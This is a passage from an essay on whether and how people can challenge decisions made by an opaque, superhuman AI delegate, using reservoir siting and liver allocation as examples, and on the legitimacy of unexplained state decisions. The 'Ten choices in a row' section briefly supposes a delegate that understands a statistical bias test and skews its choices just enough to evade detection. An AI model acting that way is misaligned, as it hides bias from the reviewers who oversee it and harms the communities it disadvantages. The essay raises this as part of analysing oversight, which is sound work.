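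The theorem describes the bank's procedure before anyone knows which model it picked, so it doesn't mean that her refusal has a 40% chance of being wrong. Once that model has refused her, the refusal is right if she deserved it, whatever the other 40 models would have done. She has shown that her result depended on an arbitrary choice, which is a good reason for the bank to look again. Agreement among the models proves even less. If all 100 refuse her, the minimum chance of error is zero, but they could all have learned the same mistake from the same records.

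### Enough to start a review

Reopening a case can take much weaker evidence than winning it. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, distinguish a *triggering standard* from an *overturn standard*. Evidence meets the triggering standard if it shows a serious possibility of error, so that somebody should review the decision. It meets the overturn standard if it is enough to reverse the decision. Huang and Grote define contestability by the triggering standard, which makes counterfactual explanations more useful than they look in the proofs by Freiesleben and colleagues.

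Sometimes a counterfactual gives even stronger grounds for a challenge. PPC Land describes a Finnish man who asked why a lender had automatically rejected him, and learned that he would have got the loan if he had been a woman or a native speaker of Swedish. He did not need to show that the system had misjudged his chance of repaying, because the lender should not have let his sex determine the outcome. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately left ethical objections like this out of their analysis, so his case does not conflict with their result.

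The difficulty is getting the right counterfactual, because many can be true of the same decision and the organisation usually chooses which one to disclose. It could tell a rejected job applicant that he needed another year's experience and omit that he would also have got an interview if he were white. Checking one forbidden characteristic at a time isn't enough, because a system that rejects a black woman might also reject a white woman and a black man but accept a white man. With ten such characteristics, there are 1,023 combinations to test.

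Huang and Grote would therefore let people put a limited number of their own questions to the system, with help from a case worker who knows the law and the subject. They limit the number because enough answers could let somebody copy the model or extract other people's private data. Their proposal shifts some power to the person affected, but she still has to suspect what went wrong before she can ask about it. The man in their example, whose bipolar disorder lowered his score on a personality test, might not have guessed that this was why he didn't get the job. Simple errors call for a simpler method. If a bank has an applicant's debts wrong, showing her the file is more likely to reveal the mistake than any number of counterfactuals.

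### Ten choices in a row

People can also look for bias across many decisions when they can't find a fault in any one of them. The following test and its numbers are the author's own illustration.

Suppose a delegate chooses ten reservoir sites over the years, and each time half of the justifiable sites are in poor districts and half in rich ones. If wealth makes no difference to its choices, each reservoir has a one-in-two chance of going to a poor district, and the chance that all ten do is (1/2)^10, or 1 in 1,024. A reviewer who saw all ten go to poor districts would have good reason to doubt that the delegate was neutral, even if she had found each of its reasons convincing.

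The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- Someone has correctly identified the justifiable sites and sorted them into poor and rich. If five of every eight are in poor districts, the chance of ten in a row rises to about 0.9%, or 1 in 110.
- The reviewer decided to look at wealth before she saw the results. If she tried 100 unrelated ways of dividing the districts, she would have about a 9% chance of finding at least one such run by luck.
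- She counts all the delegate's decisions, including any that would break the run.
- The decisions are independent, so that one choice does not affect the next.

The last assumption is the most problematic. Land in poor districts is cheaper, so a delegate that considers only cost might choose them every time. The delegate might also apply the same £1.2 million value per household to all ten decisions. If a higher value would have put every reservoir in a rich district, the run reflects one choice of value, not ten separate choices. Treating like cases alike, normally a virtue, therefore makes a long run weaker evidence of bias.

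The pattern should therefore trigger a review, but should not by itself reverse a decision. Reviewers could then ask the operator what neutral factor explains the pattern, and test that factor on cases where cost and wealth would predict different decisions.

A delegate that understood the test could also avoid failing it. It could favour rich districts by sending seven of ten reservoirs to poor ones without attracting much attention, because a neutral delegate would send at least seven there about 17% of the time. A test on 1,000 benefit decisions would easily detect a bias of that size, but a country builds far fewer reservoirs than that, and even a successful test would come too late for the first nine villages.

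### The village's challenge

Courts also recognise some grounds of challenge that do not involve prediction. A decision-maker may have lacked the authority to decide, skipped a required procedure, or treated like cases differently. The table shows how these and the other grounds would apply to the villagers' case, assuming that no human can judge the delegate's forecast about the rock.

| Ground | What the villagers might show | Does it survive? |
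|---|---|---|
| Error in a nearby case | A tiny change in the survey data would have moved the reservoir | Barely, because they can't tell whether the change should matter |
| Wrong data | The delegate missed 11 households | Yes, and it could reverse the decision |
| Neglected evidence | The delegate never saw a farm's well records | Partly, because only another AI system could weigh them |
| Predictive multiplicity | Equally good systems chose other sites | Yes, if such systems exist, but only to start a review |
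| Lack of authority | The law let the delegate displace at most 50 households | Yes, if the limit is something they can count |
| Skipped procedure | The delegate chose the valley before consultation closed | Yes, but a rerun may give the same result |
| Unlike treatment | It valued households more highly elsewhere | Yes for stated values, but not for judgements about rock |
| Pattern of results | Ten reservoirs in a row went to poor districts | Yes, but only to start a review |

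The villagers' best hope would be to find an error in the data. The valley's lead over the moor is only £12 million, so at £1.2 million per household, ten more households in the valley would make the two sites equal, and eleven would make the moor the better choice. The villagers can count their own houses, and if they found eleven households that the delegate had missed, its stated method would require it to choose the moor. They would still need luck, because a superhuman delegate would probably count correctly, and an error of only five households would not change the result.

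New evidence about the rock would be harder to use. Suppose a farmer has records showing that his well emptied within days during the 1976 drought. The villagers could insist that the delegate consider the records, but if it replied that they made no difference, nobody could tell whether it had weighed them properly. A court could at least require the operator to rerun the delegate with the records included and publish both results.

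Predictive multiplicity has a different weakness here. If six of ten equally good systems chose the valley and four chose the moor, the villagers would have shown that the choice was close or the forecast uncertain, but not that the moor was better. The 20 households on the moor could point to the six systems that chose the valley. A bank can resolve its doubts by lending to the applicant, but a reservoir has to go somewhere. The operator may also say that its delegate is better than the other systems, in which case they no longer count as equally well supported.

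A challenge based on authority works well if the law sets limits that people can check by counting. The valley contains 60 households, so a limit of 50 would settle the matter. If the law instead told the delegate to avoid "unreasonable" disruption, the villagers would again have to argue about its reasons. Legislators who want people to be able to challenge a superhuman delegate should therefore define as many of its limits as they can with numbers, maps and dates.

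Procedure is also easy to check, since the operator's logs would show when the delegate made its choice. But English courts must normally refuse to intervene if the outcome would very likely have been much the same without the error. A court has to guess what a human planner would have decided, whereas the operator of an AI delegate could add the missing consultation responses, rerun it in minutes and get the same choice of valley. That would greatly weaken procedural rights unless courts valued fair consultation for its own sake or had a different system do the rerun.

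The villagers could check whether they had been treated differently from others by looking at how much the delegate had paid to avoid displacing households elsewhere. Suppose it had spent an extra £90 million on an earlier reservoir to spare 50 households, or £1.8 million each. That is more than the £1.5 million per household at which the moor becomes the better site, so the delegate would have to explain the difference. It could probably give a plausible explanation, such as that the earlier village had more elderly residents, but the villagers could judge that explanation because it would concern people rather than geology.

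### Who decides the challenge?

Most laws on automated decisions give the final say to a human. The Dutch data protection authority's July 2025 guidance asks human reviewers to consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm left out, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025). California's regulations count a person as involved in a decision only if she knows how to interpret the system's output, analyses it and has the authority to change the result. These rules are a sensible way to prevent rubber-stamping when the reviewer could find a mistake if she tried.

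A reviewer who tries hard to judge a superhuman delegate's decisions could do more damage than one who approves them all. Suppose people challenge 1,000 decisions, of which 50 are wrong. A reviewer who can barely tell right decisions from wrong ones might overturn 30% of the wrong ones and 20% of the right ones. She would correct 15 wrong decisions and reverse 190 right ones. If each of those 190 reversals produced a wrong decision, the number of wrong decisions would rise from 50 to 225. She would do much better if she ruled only on matters she could check, such as how many houses there are, what the law permits and whether the consultation took place.

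A second AI system could judge the forecast itself, and might catch mistakes that no human would see. It would need to come from a different developer, and might still share some of the delegate's mistakes. More seriously, the villagers could assess its ruling no better than the original decision. If the two systems disagreed, a human would have to choose between them, unless a debate or a borehole could settle the point. Leaving the ruling to an AI system would also not satisfy the GDPR's right to human intervention.

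A rule could avoid the need for anyone to judge the forecast, for example by shifting the *burden of proof*, which decides who loses if the evidence is inconclusive. At present the villagers would normally have to prove that the delegate was wrong. If the burden shifted, they would only have to meet the triggering standard, and the operator would then have to satisfy a human judge that the valley was a sound choice. It is fair to ask the operator for this evidence because it controls the logs, the data and the ability to rerun the system.

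But if no human can follow the forecast, the operator can never fully satisfy the judge. Every challenge that reached this stage would succeed, including those against excellent decisions, and the government would be better off not using a superhuman delegate. The Dutch draft comes close to accepting this consequence for decisions about individuals. A narrower burden would avoid it by requiring the operator to prove specific facts a judge can assess, for example that it gave the delegate the right data, that a rerun without household incomes gave the same result, and that the delegate's borehole predictions came true.

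The other option is a *default to delay*, under which nobody may carry out a contested decision until a review has finished. It is most attractive when a mistake would be permanent, as with flooding a village, and when waiting does little harm. Uber could keep operating in London while it appealed against losing its licence, but the drivers its system suspended lost their income from the platform at once. Delaying those suspensions until review would have protected honest drivers, but it would also have let fraudulent ones carry on in the meantime.

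Delay has costs for people outside the dispute, and opponents of a decision can exploit it. Suppose each year without a new reservoir costs the region £12 million in water shortages. One year's delay would cost as much as the valley's advantage over the moor, and after two years it would have been cheaper to build on the moor at the start. The villagers would not pay most of that cost, so they would have an incentive to keep raising new objections. A fixed limit on the delay would reduce the problem. Six months would cost £6 million and give the villagers time to count the houses, read the logs and have another system check the forecast before the valley was flooded.

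## Whether reasons are owed even when results are good

Delaying the flood helps the villagers only if the decision might contain a mistake that someone could find. Suppose it contains none, because the delegate chooses sites better than any human planner could, although nobody can assess its reasons. The villagers would lose their homes because of a good decision, but they could still ask whether somebody owed them an explanation.

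Good results are easier to establish in a medical example. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 people a year need a liver transplant, and 200 of them die waiting when doctors rank patients by a published formula. In a trial, a superhuman delegate ranks the patients and 160 in 1,000 die waiting. Nobody can say why it puts one patient ahead of another.

Philosophers discuss such cases in terms of *legitimacy*, here meaning the right to make decisions that bind other people. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) argues that critics of automated decisions often appeal to legitimacy without engaging with political philosophers' work on it.

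### Authority from results

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the legal philosopher Joseph Raz made the best-known case for basing authority on results. He argued that someone normally has authority over you if following their instructions would help you act on the reasons you already have better than deciding for yourself would. A walker on a glacier, for example, already has reason to avoid crevasses, and her guide knows where they are. She doesn't need to know why he turns left, and she would lose the benefit of having a guide if she reconsidered every turn.

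This supports following the liver delegate. Hospitals already have reason to save their patients, and following the delegate saves 40 more in every 1,000. If hospitals went back to the published formula so that patients could read the reasons, 40 more people a year would die.

Raz's account gives the reservoir delegate only limited support. He thought authorities should act on reasons that apply to the people they direct, so somebody would have to show that the villagers already have good reason to give up their homes for the region's water. He later added that people must be able to tell who has legitimate authority. They can learn from a trial that the liver delegate saves lives, but they can't learn from a record of finished reservoirs that the rejected sites were worse. Raz also accepted that deciding for oneself sometimes matters more than deciding correctly, and a community might think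 this is true of moving a village.

### What the state owes the person who loses

Sarid and Ben-Zvi think good results don't remove the duty to explain. They imagine an official who refuses somebody a benefit. When the applicant asks why, the official explains who appointed her, under which laws, and how she guards against bias, but not why she refused. Even if all of this is true and reassuring, Sarid and Ben-Zvi doubt that she has treated the applicant as a rational being, because people want to know why the state used its power against them in particular. A government that answered the villagers by quoting the delegate's success rate would do much the same.

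They think failing to explain a decision is morally bad, but that accuracy or speed can outweigh this, so they don't conclude that governments must give up opaque systems. But they worry about the combined effect of many unexplained decisions. The sociologist Max Weber described a long process in which the world came to seem less mysterious to people, and officials who act on stated reasons were part of it. If bail, visas and tax inspections all came to depend on inscrutable predictions, each change might be worthwhile, yet people would end up living under a state they could no longer understand. A government that weighed harms and benefits one decision at a time could miss this.

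In Kafka's novel *The Trial*, the authorities arrest and execute Josef K. without telling him the charge. He can't obey rules he doesn't know, prove that he kept them, or argue for better ones. Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, calls the ability to do these things *informed self-advocacy* and argues that people need it under any powerful institution they can't avoid. On this view, they have a right to explanations because explanations protect this interest better than the alternatives do, without placing an unreasonable burden on others.

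The right is fairly modest, covering the relevant rules, the main reasons for them, what people can do to meet them, and free help from an expert. Australia's "Robodebt" scheme shows how useful this can be. The system spread each benefit claimant's yearly income evenly across the year, so the government wrongly accused many seasonal workers of overclaiming. Once campaigners publicised the method, people could correct their debts without knowing how the system had processed their own files.

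Under Vredenburgh's proposal, the right rules out opaque procedures that impose serious harms or decide entitlements, if people can't find out how to comply with the rules. It allows vaguer explanations when an institution hands out benefits. The valley case involves a serious harm, although the villagers could not have avoided it by behaving differently. A liver could be a benefit or, in a country with a public health service, an entitlement. It seems wrong for 40 lives a year to depend on that classification.

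*No right to an explanation* argues that people usually have no right to an explanation. It holds that even the principle that citizens owe one another reasons they can all accept does not usually support such a right.

### What it owes everybody else

In *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, Lazar (2022) argues that the duty to explain is owed mainly to the whole political community. Using power for good ends isn't enough. The right people must also use it in the right way, and citizens must be able to tell that they are. Lazar imagines a town that secretly picks 1,000 residents at random to enforce its litter laws and keeps no record of their names. When one of them orders you to pick up some litter, neither of you can show that he has authority, so Lazar thinks the town has failed to give him any.

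On this view, somebody who lives 100 miles from the valley also has a complaint if nobody can explain the decision. But much of what Lazar asks for concerns the system as a whole. The operator could disclose which law authorised the delegate, what data it used and whether it treated like cases alike. It could not disclose why the delegate preferred the valley, and Lazar thinks a self-governing community should have some access to that too. He compares a community without that access to a man who lives by his horoscope. Things may go well for the man, but he has less control over his life than somebody who makes the same choices and understands why they are good.

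Lazar accepts London's argument that in medicine accuracy can matter more than explanation, because trials can measure the results, patients have grounds to trust their doctors, and doctors and patients want the same thing. Of these, the liver delegate has only the trial results in its favour. Its patients compete with one another, so a patient it passes over can't assume that it was on her side. Even so, Lazar accepts that an extremely valuable goal can outweigh a lack of legitimacy, and saving 40 lives a year might qualify.

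Danaher (2016), in *The Threat of Algocracy*, bases a similar worry on the work of the philosopher David Estlund, who argues that people should not rule merely because they are better at recognising good political decisions. A dietitian may know what you should eat without having the right to choose your meals. People who know best still have to justify their power in terms that others can accept.

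Danaher applies this to *algocracy*, by which he means government organised by algorithms. His example is an Amazon warehouse where software assigns each item to any free space, so a book may sit beside a kettle. Workers know the purpose is efficiency, but they can't find anything without the software. Danaher thinks that when a government can back its decisions with force, citizens need to know more than a system's purpose. They must also be able to examine the factors the system relies on, though not every detail.

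In *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, Volkov (2025) replies that opacity makes a government illegitimate only when it leads to violations of the public's rights or of duties owed to the public. Algorithms don't seem to have those duties in the way human rulers do. But the government that installed the reservoir delegate does have them, so the villagers could direct their complaint at it.

### Four hundred pages nobody can follow

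Suppose every household receives the 400 pages, but nobody can follow the argument about the rock. For Raz, the pages would matter only as evidence that the delegate is reliable, and they are poor evidence if nobody can test them. The pages would also do little for self-advocacy because, as Vredenburgh points out, people can't use an explanation they don't understand, and a false one may harm them.

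*Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* (Metikoš and Van Domselaar, 2025) distinguishes the instrumental value of contesting a decision, which is correcting errors, from its intrinsic value in respecting people's dignity. An explanation could likewise show respect without being useful. But for Sarid and Ben-Zvi, respect means helping a person understand for herself why the decision went against her, so an honest admission that nobody can explain the forecast would be more respectful than pages that only look like an explanation. The government should still publish the pages, because the villagers can check the number of houses now and somebody may learn to follow the rest later.

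The villagers may also want someone to listen to them. Pasquale argues that officials have a duty to consider a case themselves, and that they can't hand this duty over to a machine. In the Australian case *Tickner v Chapman*, a minister had to decide about a proposed development on land that Aboriginal women held sacred. He relied on a summary of the submissions, and the court held that he had to consider their contents himself. A minister could read the villagers' letters and understand what they would lose, but he couldn't judge whether the forecast justified that loss without trusting the delegate.

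### When a few experts understand

If instead five hydrologists could follow the forecast after years of study, Raz's account would require nothing more, provided the hydrologists were reliable. Vredenburgh also relies on experts, because people can't master every institution that affects them. When Indiana automated its welfare applications, claimants received notices saying "failure to cooperate" and no longer had a caseworker who could tell them which signature was missing. Lazar generally wants explanations that a reasonably competent citizen could use, but he would let a government explain secret systems, such as military ones, to the public's representatives in private.

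Danaher thinks that in politics it is not enough for experts to understand a system. If citizens have to obey it because five specialists approve of it, the specialists have gained the kind of power that Estlund objected to.

That worry is weaker if the experts only advise. People cross bridges whose safety they could never calculate, but that doesn't mean engineers rule over these people. Engineers can disagree in public, and somebody else decides whether to build the bridge. The five hydrologists could protect the villagers in a similar way if the villagers chose at least one of them and any of them could publish a dissent. They would offer much less protection if all five worked for the delegate's developer.

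### Agreeing in advance

A country could also vote in advance to accept the delegate's decisions. Lazar compares such a vote to one person's consent, which may count for little if she doesn't know what she is consenting to. Yet patients validly consent to operations they couldn't understand in detail, because they know the purpose, the main risks and the alternatives. Voters could know the same things about the liver delegate. Most don't know whether they will ever need a liver, so they have reason to prefer a 16% risk of dying on the waiting list to a 20% risk.

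Voters would also need to know who bears the risk. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 patients have a rare disease. Under the formula, 20 of them and 180 of the other patients die. Under the delegate, 30 of them and 130 others die. Total deaths fall from 200 to 160, but the risk for people with the rare disease rises from 20% to 30%. Voters could learn this from the results alone, and might forbid the delegate to make any group worse off.

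Advance consent is harder to justify for reservoirs. People on flat land know that nobody will flood their homes, so they could outvote people in the valleys at no risk to themselves. Voters also couldn't undo the flooding of a village, though they could change their minds about the liver delegate after a year.

Sarid and Ben-Zvi suggest that if a statute expressly allowed officials to use an inscrutable system, the officials could at least show that they had followed the law. Even then, the villagers wouldn't know why the delegate chose their valley.

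### Leaving the methods to the delegate

If only results matter, a government should delegate every kind of decision on which the delegate has a good enough record. That would include decisions about livers but probably not about reservoirs. A government that delegated only the decisions it could explain would keep control of both, and 40 more people would die each year. Few of these philosophers would insist on that policy. Even Danaher doubts that people should simply resist algocracy, because it can bring better results and may be less biased than human officials.

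A compromise is for people to choose the aims and leave the technical questions to the delegate, much as the British government sets an inflation target and leaves the Bank of England to meet it. This would partly meet Estlund's objection, since the delegate would advise on how to reach a goal but not choose it.

The main difficulty is that technical choices carry value judgements. Lazar warns that designing such systems involves countless small ones, which people overlook if they consider only the results. Suppose voters tell the liver delegate to save as many lives as possible, and two patients would die within months without a transplant. With one, the first patient, aged 70, would have a 95% chance of surviving one year and a 30% chance of surviving ten. The second, aged 40, would have chances of 90% and 60%. Medical knowledge can't determine whether to count survival after one year or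 after ten, but the older patient gets the liver under the first measure and the younger one gets it under the second.

The reservoir delegate has to decide how much a cost eighty years from now should count today. Planners usually reduce future costs by a fixed percentage a year. At 3%, £100 million of damage in eighty years counts as about £9 million today, and at 1%, about £45 million. The £36 million difference is three times the valley's lead over the moor, so the choice of percentage, which looks like a technical detail, could decide which village has to move.

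The operator could rerun the delegate with different settings, report which settings changed the choice of site, and let citizens decide those. With 100 such settings and two options each, changing them one at a time would take 100 reruns, and in pairs another 4,950. But somebody would first have to notice that a setting involved a value judgement. Once someone points it out, anyone can see that a 3% rate involves one. A similar judgement could be part of a method that no hydrologist has mastered, and citizens would then depend on the delegate to tell them which of its technical choices they should make themselves.
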